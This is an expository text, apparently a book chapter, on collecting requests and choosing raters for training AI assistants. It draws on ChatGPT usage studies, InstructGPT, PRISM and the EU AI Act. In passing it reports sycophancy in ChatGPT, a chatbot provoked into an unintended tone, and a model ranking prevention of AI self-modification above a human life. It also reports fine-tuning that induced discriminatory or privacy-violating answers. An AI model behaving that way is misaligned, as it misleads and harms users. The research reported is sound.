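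That admission comes from OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which also compares the misuse the company had expected with what it found. Before giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, OpenAI had worried particularly about influence operations (organised disinformation campaigns). It later caught hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had not thought of some of these uses, and had not expected others to be so common. The account gives no counts for each type of misuse. OpenAI may also have overlooked more of it, because it had built its detection around the misuse it expected.

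OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's outputs as a precaution, because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot of longer outputs with a small number of customers and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts promoting misleading content could be the greater risk. The pilot let OpenAI correct an assumption that would have been hard to check by discussion.

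Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* (2023) reports that in the first week of the Bing search engine's chatbot, in February 2023, people were using it for "social entertainment", which the company had not fully envisioned. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone that its designers did not intend. A few sessions lasted two hours. A dataset of single questions and short exchanges would have contained nothing like these sessions. The average rating was also of little use for detecting the problem, since 71% of ratings of the AI-powered answers were positive. Microsoft expected that most people would never run into the problem.

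The third surprise developed more slowly. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier. By then ChatGPT had been public for more than two years, so OpenAI had plenty of real conversations to learn from. But it could not tell from the previous year's conversations how much this use would grow.

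### How the use of ChatGPT changed

The best public record of such changes is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. The economists sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. To protect privacy, nobody read the messages. A language model sorted them by topic and judged whether each was probably part of someone's job, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

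In June 2024, 53% of messages were unrelated to work. A year later, 73% were. Work-related messages more than tripled over that year, from 213 million a day to 716 million, but other messages grew eightfold.

Most of the shift toward non-work use of ChatGPT came from existing users changing their habits rather than from new users bringing different ones. The researchers grouped people by when they had signed up. Later groups used ChatGPT less for work, but the non-work share also rose within every group, and the earliest users' share stayed close to the overall share. A builder who had predicted exactly who would join, and weighted the data to match, would still have been wrong about what those users would ask.

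The users changed as well. In the first few months after the launch in November 2022, about 80% of active users with a recognisably gendered first name had a typically masculine one. By June 2025 the share had fallen to 48%. For a while the early users were the only real users available, but they were a poor sample of the people who came later.

The mix of topics has since shifted further. OpenAI now publishes statistics from a million messages a month, and *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines them in detail. The table gives each topic's share of messages at the start and end of the series. The last column is the weight a builder would have to give a July 2024 request on that topic to match the later mix, calculated as in the A/B example.

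| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | 0.63 |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% | 1.08 |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% | 0.34 |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% | 4.40 |
| Everything else | 24.3% | 37.1% | 1.53 |

These weights are mostly modest, and the share of requests for practical guidance barely changed. By the formula for effective sample size, 10,000 requests from 2024 would be as informative as about 7,100 equally weighted ones. At this level of detail, old data remains fairly useful after two years, provided the builder knows the new share of each type of request.

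Reweighting old requests by category doesn't account for changes within a category. Chatterji and colleagues saw media requests jump in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained new image-making abilities, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports another rise after a new image model came out in April 2026. A picture request from 2024 is still a request to the older tool, even if it is counted 4.4 times. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming may have declined partly because programmers moved to other products, including OpenAI's own coding agent, which these statistics leave out. A builder forecasting how a system will be used therefore also has to forecast its abilities and the competing products.

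Over the same period, the non-work share rose from 48.4% to 67.8%. It also rose in the earlier series, which put it at 73% in June 2025. The two series can't be compared directly because OpenAI has since enlarged its samples and revised the earlier months, as Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*.

People also keep changing how they use a system for months after they start. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of accounts opened since October 2025. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. A two-week pilot would mainly record how beginners use the system.

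Predictions based on a similar product or on public discussion can also be wrong. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming. They contrast this with an earlier study of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations. The two figures have different denominators, but there is still a large gap when only work use is compared, because technical help of every kind made up just over 10% of ChatGPT's work messages in July 2025. A builder who copied either product's mix for the other would have collected the wrong requests. Public discussion was the source for a researcher who gathered examples of AI use from sites such as Reddit and concluded that therapy and companionship were the most common use. In ChatGPT, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. People probably post more often about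 conversations that moved them than about routine tasks such as reformatting a table.

That 1.9% also shows the risk of allocating data by frequency alone. A builder who did so would give only one request in fifty to the use that OpenAI now believes it must treat with great care. At the volume of June 2025, 1.9% would come to about 50 million messages a day. The figure probably undercounts personal advice, because the classification put questions about health and self-care under practical guidance. The sample also left out conversations that users had deleted and people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages, both of which may be more common when the subject is private.

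### A single purpose and many

Predicting who will use a system and for what should be easier when the system does only one thing. Google built a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. In laboratory tests it was about as accurate as specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand. The model's purpose was clear, and its users were nurses who already took these photographs as part of their job.

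Yet most of the clinics had no room that the nurses could darken properly, so many photographs came out dim or blurred. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to assess, and under the protocol those patients then had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections held up the queue, because every image had to go to a remote server. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part, knowing that a referral could mean a long journey. The developers had correctly predicted who would use the system and for what, but not the conditions in the clinics or the burden of a referral on patients. Watching an ordinary day at the clinics beforehand would have revealed much of this.

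The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes parts of the forecasting procedure compulsory for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Providers must assess the risks of both a system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The intended purpose is the use that the provider has in mind, including the specific context and conditions, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

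Article 10 then bases its data requirements on the forecast. Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, they must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Providers have to state their assumptions about what the data measures and identify any gaps. The rule addresses mismatches such as using data from well-lit rooms for a system meant for dim ones. The article also lists labelling among the practices that providers must manage, but it doesn't require labellers to share the values of the people who will use the system.

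These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit, and until August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The dates may have changed since, so builders will need to check the current text of the Act.

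General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, fit this scheme badly because their purpose, helping people with whatever they ask, is too broad to define a population or setting for the data to represent. The Act has separate rules for them, which have applied since August 2025. Providers must supply documentation, including a public summary of the training content, and those with the most powerful models must also assess large-scale risks. None of these rules requires the data to suit a particular setting. If another company turns such a model into a tool for screening job applicants, that company becomes responsible for a high-risk system. It must show that the data is suitable, although someone else chose most of it without recruitment in mind. It can collect its own data for further training and testing, but how far Article 10 applies to the original training data is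 debatable.

The computer company Woolgar studied had a version of this problem in the 1980s. One employee said that a specification for secondary-school teachers alone would have been easy to write. But the company also wanted to sell to primary schools, universities, businesses and government, so it had to look for the design that best fit all of them. The employee said "Who knows?" about what the best fit would mean.

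## Collecting requests that resemble real use

Once the builder has a forecast, they must find requests that match it. No bereaved user has written to the funeral-home assistant yet, so the requests must come from other sources, all of which have gaps.

| Source | Covers well | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, or a language model working for them | Every feature and document they know about | Short, vague or unanswerable requests |
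| Raters | Any task the instructions ask for | Sensitive matters, unless the instructions ask for them |
| Waiting-list applications | Purposes that applicants have in mind | Users' own wording, and uses they discover later |
| Academic datasets | Tasks with answers that are easy to score | Open-ended writing and advice |
| Early users | Real needs in people's own words | Later users, and tasks the early version does badly |
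| Public logs | Real conversations in large numbers | People who would not share theirs |

### Invented requests

Ouyang and colleagues used several of these sources in turn to build InstructGPT. When they began, OpenAI's customers were using GPT-3, which continued text and did not reliably follow instructions. A customer who wanted baby names might type a numbered list with the first two names filled in and let the model continue it. Customers rarely sent plain instructions, so the researchers asked contractors to write some.

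The contractors invented arbitrary tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote requests to fit purposes that people had named when applying for access to OpenAI's models. To keep the applicants anonymous, another contractor first turned their applications into vague descriptions of tasks. The applications supplied real purposes, but the contractors had to guess how the applicants would phrase a request and in what circumstances they would make it.

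OpenAI trained a first model on this material and released it to some customers in early 2021. The researchers could then collect instructions that customers typed into the Playground, where a notice warned that OpenAI might train on what they wrote. The researchers removed near-duplicates and took no more than about 200 requests from any one organisation. This limit kept a few busy customers from dominating the data, but it also made the data a less accurate record of how common each use was.

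Contractors wrote 89% of the requests for the example answers and 20% of those for the comparisons. All the requests for reinforcement learning came from customers. The 89% makes the contractors' requests look more varied than they were, because the researchers often made several training items from one instruction by changing the examples attached to it.

The contractors' requests were also much longer, with a median of 324 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 67 for customers, probably because of those attached examples. Sensitive content appeared in 0.9% of the requests used for example answers, which were mostly the contractors' own, and in 6.9% of those used for comparisons, which were mostly from customers. People inventing tasks as part of their job are unlikely to include personal confessions.

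Language models can now generate requests far more cheaply. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, measured what such requests miss, using a chatbot for students at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. A Google tool generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. Before releasing the chatbot, the researchers also asked students for questions about their studies that they had recently needed answered, and 89 students supplied 322.

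The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions averaged 6.8. Some students wrote only "Timetable?". Class schedules accounted for 27% of the students' questions but 8% of the generated ones, and no generated question was about the academic calendar, which made up 7.5% of the students' questions. About half of the students' questions could not be answered from a single page, because they were too vague or needed live or personal information. The tool wrote each generated question from a page that answered it.

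The chatbot's document search put the right page among its top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the search method, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' answerable questions. The method that did best on the generated questions was the slowest, and it did no better than the others on the students' questions. Generating more questions would not have helped much, since a random 165 of them already covered 93% of the categories in the full set. The students were recalling questions for a survey, so what they type into the chatbot may be different. Still, asking 89 people was enough to expose the main gaps, and the funeral company could do the same by asking recent customers what they had wanted to know in the first week.

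### What the instructions do

The instructions people get when they write requests for a dataset strongly affect what they write about. PRISM, the dataset that supplied the choices for the experiment with US quotas, can be used to test this directly. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They asked each person for six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something that reflected the person's values, and two about something controversial where they lived.

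The researchers then sorted the opening messages into 22 topics, leaving out the 30% that fitted none. People asked to discuss something controversial tended to raise abortion, gender or the Israel–Palestine conflict. Those asked to talk about their values tended to raise relationships, job searches and religion, while those free to choose any subject tended towards recipes, travel and popular culture. Climate change was the only topic that did not vary significantly with the instructions.

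Identity predicted topics much less well. The researchers estimated how much belonging to a particular group, such as women or people over a certain age, changed the chance of raising each topic when the instructions were the same. Only 11% of these estimates were statistically significant, though that is more than chance would produce at the strict threshold they used. Some of the links are unsurprising, such as older people talking more about elections and travel. Real differences are hard to detect in small groups, so 11% probably understates how often identity matters.

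A builder therefore can't count on a diverse set of raters to produce a diverse set of requests. To get requests about grief, the builder will probably have to ask for them. But then the builder can't use the set to estimate how often users bring up grief.

### Academic datasets

FLAN and T0, two large collections of language tasks built before chatbots were popular, consist of existing research datasets rewritten as instructions, such as to classify a review or answer a question about a passage. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and compared the two resulting models with InstructGPT on real customers' requests. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time.

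Part of this advantage came from RLHF, which the FLAN and T0 models had not had. A closer comparison is with the model trained only on the contractors' example answers. The FLAN model won against it about 30% of the time and the T0 model about 27%, so about 13,000 examples made for the purpose were more effective training data than a million academic ones.

Ouyang and colleagues attributed this partly to the mix of tasks. Academic datasets favour tasks that a computer can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also thought the academic requests were less varied. However, the example answers differed as well as the requests, so the experiment can't show how much the requests alone contributed.

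### Real requests from other people

Requests from real users avoid the problems of invented ones, but they come from particular people using a particular product. The customers who wrote half-finished lists for GPT-3 had adapted to what it could do. Early users can also differ from later ones, as ChatGPT's did.

Location matters too. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a study also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They recruited participants through Clickworker, a site for small paid online tasks, and paid them for their entire ChatGPT history. In each country, 55% to 64% of conversations were personal. Work and coursework each made up about a fifth of the total.

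When the researchers grouped each country's conversations by content, the largest group in Pakistan was translation between Urdu and English, at 7.2%. In India and Brazil, the largest was health. Current affairs came second in Nigeria, and religious questions were common in Nigeria and Pakistan but not in the other two countries. OpenAI's standard categories hide many of these differences, because a question about symptoms and one about religious practice can both count as "practical guidance". Someone who built a set of requests to match those categories could leave out religion without noticing.

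Some of the differences may come from who took part. In India 77% of participants were men and the median age was 25, while in Brazil most were women and the median age was 32. People who do paid tasks online also do different work from office staff, and many participants were students.

Restricting the set to English would remove some kinds of request more than others. In the Indian sample, 89% of conversations in which people wanted a task done were in English, compared with 69% of those in which they mainly expressed feelings or reflections. Most of that gap came from differences in topic. One of the researchers read 400 of the expressive conversations and found that nearly all contained a request, which usually made sense only in light of what the person had disclosed. For example, one Brazilian user asked for an explanation of a Bible verse, then described preparing for a religious role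 that an illness was making hard to fulfil. A builder who kept only the first sentence would lose that context.

Many builders have no access to private histories, so they use public logs. The best known is WildChat, whose creators gave free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,845 WildChat conversations from April 2023 to July 2025 that appeared to come from Australia. It classed 61% as related to work, compared with 37% in OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT worldwide.

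WildChat itself probably explains much of the high share of work conversations from Australia, though Ma and colleagues suggest that Australians may use ChatGPT more for getting tasks done. In WildChat's conversations from the United States, 51% were about work, also well above the worldwide figure for ChatGPT. The researchers counted academic activity as work, which may have raised the Australian share further. Of the Australian conversations, 11% were in Persian, far above the share of Australians who speak it. A few heavy users, or people abroad connecting through Australian servers, could account for that.

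Only 1,288 of the conversations, or 3.4%, referred to anything specifically Australian. These included disputes over car warranties, questions about university entrance scores and complaints that relied on Australian consumer law. A log from the target users' country may therefore contain few requests that need local knowledge.

Differences between groups of users can affect a model's performance even when all the data comes from a single log. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, divided WildChat's English-language users by how early they had joined and how often they wrote. They trained small open models on one group's requests, with the answers OpenAI's models had given, and tested them on another group's requests. GPT-4o, acting as judge, compared each one with a matched model, trained on the second group's data,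 and preferred the matched model 88% of the time. Across all their tests, which also covered changes of period and place, it preferred the matched model 73% of the time.

These figures count wins and don't measure how much better the winning answers were. The matched models may also have been trained on better answers, since people who joined late probably got their answers from newer OpenAI models. Even so, the figures suggest that "real user requests" should not be treated as a single kind of data.

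### Why settings matter for values

A gap in the requests can affect the values a system expresses as well as the quality of its answers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models (two versions of Llama, one each of Qwen and Mistral, and Claude Sonnet 4.6) make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. The models chose between the same pairs while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no writing task.

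One experiment had language models compare 15 countries on six questions, such as which has the more interesting culture or is more democratic. For each model and question, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of settings. They differed significantly in 37% of the 300 tests. As a control, the researchers reworded the questions for one of the Llama models, and its choices differed significantly in 10% of tests. When they changed how randomly the model picked its words, its choices differed significantly in 5% of tests, about what chance alone would give.

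In another experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, including saved lives, sums of money, the welfare of animals and the fate of an AI system. Their overall rankings hardly changed between settings (the average correlation was 0.96). But the exchange rates between outcomes, such as how much money was worth one life, did change. The researchers calculated these rates from estimates of how strongly each model valued each outcome. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one person's death for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

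Forced choices like these differ greatly from ordinary requests, and a model may simply be tailoring its answers to a teacher or a video audience. The researchers did not try to separate that from a change in the model's own preferences, though the practical problem for a builder is similar either way. Tests in one setting can confirm a model's broad priorities, but its finer trade-offs need testing in the settings where people will use it.

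Training data from one setting can also make behaviour worse in another, even when every example is good. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models, two Llama and two Qwen, on sets of 1,000 unobjectionable questions and answers. They then asked the models similarly structured questions about a setting where the same behaviour would be wrong. For example, it is sensible to advise a scientist to keep research data so that others can check it, but the same advice may be wrong for an app that holds its users' private data. Another language model judged which answers were harmful or otherwise unacceptable. The ranges below cover the four models.

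| Training examples | Test questions | Unacceptable before | Unacceptable after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Dangerous acts by animals or soldiers | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The effect was large but narrow. Training on farm animals did little harm to answers about physical safety, and scores on three general tests of behaviour changed by a few percentage points at most. A builder who ran only general tests could easily miss the problem. General safety examples did not reliably fix it, even when the researchers added 4,000 to the original 1,000 examples. In the privacy case, 50 good examples from the affected setting returned the rate to its starting level, so a builder needs few examples to fix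 the problem but has to have thought of the right setting.

These percentages don't estimate how often this happens in practice. A language model wrote the test questions to mirror the training examples, and Bakman and colleagues then made them harder. Rewording the questions reduced the effect without removing it. The researchers also found a milder effect with Dolly, a public training set they had not designed. They selected 391 Dolly questions that ask for a choice among options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these were more likely than models trained on 391 random Dolly questions to give discriminatory answers about which job applicants to avoid.

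If the funeral company trained its assistant on messages between staff, who rightly share details of a family's arrangements with one another, the assistant could learn to share those details with strangers too. To prevent this, the builder should add requests in which a stranger asks for the same details, with answers in which the assistant declines to give them.

### Checking a request set

Suppose a builder has 10,000 requests with the same mix as the Australian part of WildChat and expects the new assistant's users to behave like ChatGPT users in general. Ma and colleagues report both mixes, broken down by what the user wanted. The weights work as in the A/B example.

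| What the user wants | Request set | Expected use | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task done | 74.8% | 39.8% | 0.53 |
| Information or advice | 13.9% | 42.1% | 3.03 |
| To express something | 11.3% | 18.1% | 1.60 |

The builder should sort the set with the same categories and instructions that produced the expected mix, and count in the same unit. The comparison here is imperfect because OpenAI counts messages, while Ma and colleagues counted conversations.

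For the two mixes to match, 35% of requests would have to change category, which is half the sum of the gaps: (35.0 + 28.2 + 6.8) / 2. If the builder had sorted a random 1,000 of the requests, each share would have a margin of error of at most about 3 percentage points, so chance can't explain a gap this large. Kucia and Gawlik also checked for chance. On a scale from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (no overlap), their generated questions were 0.203 away from the students' questions. Random subsets of the generated questions, similar in size to the students' set, were only about 0.016 away from the full generated set.

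The builder can reweight the requests or collect more. With the weights in the table, the 10,000 requests are equivalent to about 5,600 equally weighted ones. To match the expected mix without weighting or discarding any requests, the builder would need about 6,500 more requests for information or advice and 2,300 more in which people express something.

The same requests match expected use more closely when sorted by topic. Writing makes up 33.2% of the set (28.1% expected), practical guidance 14.7% (28.8% expected), and self-expression 16.7% (7.5% expected). The remaining topics make up about 35%, as expected. Only 14% of the requests would have to change category, and after weighting the set would have an effective size of about 8,400 requests. A builder who checked only topics might reasonably accept the set, even though it has about a third of the expected number of requests for information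 or advice.

The most useful categories are those that change what a good answer would be. For the funeral assistant, these might include whether the person asking is a relative, a friend or a member of staff, how recent the death was, and whether the family is religious. If one of these categories is empty, the builder has to find people in that situation and ask them what they would write.

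## Choosing the people who rate the answers

The funeral company has collected its requests and now needs people to judge the answers. It could ask its own managers, funeral directors, recently bereaved families or contractors from a hiring site. The right choice depends on what the company will use the ratings for.

### What a rater is for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In one of them, *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. The designers can overrule a rating simply because they disagree with it, and should hire people who tend to judge as they do.

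When ratings serve as *evidence*, the raters know something the designers don't. If it is a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, the designers need experts. If it is what other people think, such as whether a joke would offend them, the designers need a cross-section of those people or raters who are unusually good at judging what the others think.

Under *authority*, raters have a right to decide, whether or not some outside standard makes their answer correct. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. A lone contractor has no such right, but a group might gain it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agree to follow its decisions.

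The funeral company may need all of these:

| Question for the raters | Role | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Does this reply have the tone the company wants? | Extension | People who judge tone as the managers do |
| Is this advice on registering a death correct? | Evidence about facts | Registrars and funeral directors |
| Would a grieving family find this reply cold? | Evidence about people | A cross-section of bereaved families |
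| Should the assistant mention cheaper funerals when nobody has asked? | Authority | A random panel from the areas the company serves |

When two raters disagree about the company's tone, at least one has misjudged what the managers want, so removing raters who often disagree with the rest would improve the answers to that question. But it would worsen the answers about whether a reply is cold, because raters who disagree about that may both be right about families like their own. Coyne recommends collecting ratings separately for different kinds of question, with suitable raters and instructions for each.

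Raters can sometimes combine these roles. If the managers want to follow families' wishes, raters can help by reporting those wishes, and the company should choose raters for their knowledge of families. But it can't choose raters because they agree with the managers and then claim that they represent the public.

Ouyang and colleagues mixed the roles when they built InstructGPT. Coyne classes the project as extension because they acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When screening applicants, they looked for about 75% agreement with the researchers' labels. Yet they also asked applicants which cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for, which treats raters as a source of evidence. In the final evaluations, they told raters to consider, in borderline cases, "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". A rater who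 likes the religious reply but expects OpenAI to like the secular one can't tell which to choose. Coyne suspects that unclear instructions of this kind partly explain why raters so often disagree.

### Who the raters have been

Of the papers that Kirk and colleagues reviewed in 2023, 50 used human feedback to steer large language models. Most of these relied on fewer than 100 people. Twenty people supplied 80% of the feedback in one Anthropic dataset, and five people supplied half of the feedback for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web.

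The formula for effective sample size shows how narrow these groups were. Suppose the 20 Anthropic raters contributed equally, 4% each, and the remaining 20% came from a huge crowd. The whole group would have been equivalent to only 1/(20 × 0.04²) ≈ 31 people contributing equally, and any other split among the 20 would give a lower figure. The same calculation gives at most 20 for WebGPT. A busy rater provides information about many requests, but always from one person's point of view. A builder can keep a few raters from dominating the data by capping the number of judgements per person, as OpenAI did with requests per customer.

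According to the review, the raters were overwhelmingly English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, aged 25 to 34 and with master's degrees. This profile is based on limited information because only nine of the 50 papers documented their raters well. InstructGPT's contractors only partly fit this profile. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, nine in ten had a degree, and none was 65 or older. A pool like this would be a poor choice for the funeral company, whose customers include many widows and widowers.

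For legal reasons, Ouyang and colleagues could not select contractors by demographic traits, so they could not choose to hire older people. They instead asked applicants which groups they could speak about. Another option is to recruit through a research panel, as PRISM's researchers did with Prolific. Their British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender.

According to an analysis by Chalkidis, cited by Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) in *Position*, the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. The older figures may therefore be a poor guide to who rates the answers of current assistants. Anyone who builds on another company's model also takes on its choice of raters, usually without being able to check it. For new datasets, Kirk and colleagues recommend attaching a pseudonymous identifier to every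 rating and publishing the raters' backgrounds as far as privacy allows.

### From one set of raters to another

A narrow pool of raters would matter less if people's judgements were similar. InstructGPT offers some evidence that they are. Its reward models were only 2.8 percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences of raters left out of training than those of the raters they were trained on.

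However, the test was likely to show only a small drop, because all these raters had passed the same screening and asked their questions in the same chat room. A reward model can also do well on new raters by learning only what nearly everyone prefers, such as answers that make sense and follow the instruction. It might then show no drop and still fail to predict whether a mourner wants a prayer.

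The results from the separate team of unscreened contractors are a little more reassuring. These contractors agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened team, so screening does not explain why raters agreed as much as they did. The unscreened team's preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 is weaker evidence, because that comparison was easy. The original raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. People with very different values could agree that only InstructGPT followed instructions, but choosing between two competent answers to a bereaved person is harder.

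Both teams also came from the same suppliers. They mostly judged answers to customers' requests, and there were no opinions from the customers to compare with theirs. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor may have misread what a customer intended.

A better test would include the customers. When the funeral company asks recent customers what they wanted to know, it could show each customer two answers to their own question and record which they prefer. The company's raters would then judge the same pairs. If the reward model predicts 72% of new raters' choices but only 60% of customers' choices, the 12-point gap is an error that InstructGPT's tests could not have detected.

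### Changing who is asked

In PRISM, the same people wrote the requests and judged the answers. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message. The participant rated each reply on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number.

Kirk and colleagues turned these scores into a ranking by treating every pair of replies to the same message as a contest. They then imagined a group that starts with one model and is repeatedly offered another, chosen at random. The group switches with a probability equal to the new model's share of wins against the current one. A model's final score is the fraction of time the group would spend with it in the long run.

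The models' ranking changed with the subject of conversation. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. The ranking also changed with the participants' location. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa.

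Some of this movement is probably chance. Only 60 of the 1,500 participants were from Asia and 118 from Africa. In random samples of 100 participants, support was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models, so the winner depended heavily on who was in the sample. When the researchers changed the method of calculation, the models at the very top and bottom held their places better than those in the middle. Even so, a builder who asks 100 people to choose between similar models could get a different winner by asking another 100.

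The scores also partly reflect style. A refusal lowered a reply's score by about 9 points, and each additional 100 characters raised it by nearly 3 points. All such features together explained only 6% of the variation. Still, two groups may rank replies differently because one minds refusals more, rather than because of a deeper difference in values.

### When one group chooses for everyone

A change in ranking does not matter much if the two models are about equally good for everybody. Kirk and colleagues therefore also estimated how much people lose when somebody else chooses their model. Ideally, they would have trained a separate model on each group's feedback, but this was beyond the scope of their study. They instead let groups choose among the 21 existing models:

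1. **Pick the choosers.** From the American participants, the researchers drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people. They also drew groups of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over.
2. **Let them choose.** They averaged the scores that each chooser had given each model in opening exchanges, then averaged these across the group. The model with the highest result won.
3. **Impose the winner on others.** They looked up the average score that the winning model had received from each of four populations: all American participants, those who were not men, those who were not white, and those under 45. This average was their measure of welfare.
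4. **Repeat.** They drew each kind of group many times, because one draw might be lucky, and compared the resulting spreads of welfare. One way of picking choosers counted as better than another if it was at least as likely to reach any given level of welfare.

They then did the same with a second measure of welfare, the proportion of times people rated a model highest when they saw it. This avoids assuming that everybody uses the scale in the same way.

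Smaller groups of raters were more likely to choose a model that served people badly. Groups of 100 men also made worse choices for the population as a whole than mixed groups of the same size. Choosing raters from only one demographic group tended to reduce the welfare of people outside it. The British sample gave similar results.

One finding looks strange at first. Groups of 100 white people chose better for the whole population than representative groups did, but worse for people who were not white. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 70% of the population is white, and two models receive these average scores:

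| | White people | Everyone else | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 72 | 60 | 68.4 |
| Model 2 | 68 | 66 | 67.4 |

White choosers see a gap of 4 points and will usually pick model 1. Representative choosers see a gap of only 1 point, so chance will often lead them to pick model 2. The white group therefore picks the model with the higher overall average more reliably, but that model is 6 points worse for everyone else. Whether the white group chooses better depends on whether the builder cares only about the average.

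No single model was most people's favourite. Among the American participants, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared with three others picked at random, compared with 25% by pure chance. Its share would be lower if people could compare all 21 models. Someone who preferred another model may have liked this one almost as much, so the result does not mean that 55% of people were badly served.

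The experiment has other limits. Kirk and colleagues could not tell whether groups chose differently because they wanted different things or because they had talked about different subjects, which suited different models. The samples were also small, and the models date from 2023. The results give builders good reason to avoid very small or one-sided groups of raters, but they don't show how much training on a wider group would improve a model.

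### Do raters have stable preferences?

Widening the sample helps only if the additional people have preferences to report. Drawing on decades of survey research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings do not reflect a preference at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave only weakly related answers. People often answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant, and others form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

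Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in PRISM. They found 683 cases in which a participant had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of these the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the message, reply and model were identical. The researchers judged that in 25 of them the participant probably had no real preference. One person, for example, rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, the participant seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. One participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

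These 44 cases can't show how common such ratings are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. In four-fifths of the near-identical pairs, the two scores were within 15 points. PRISM's participants also saw several replies together, so a greeting may have sometimes scored badly because it appeared beside a better one. And inconsistent opinions about "Hello" do little harm, since few users will mind which greeting they get.

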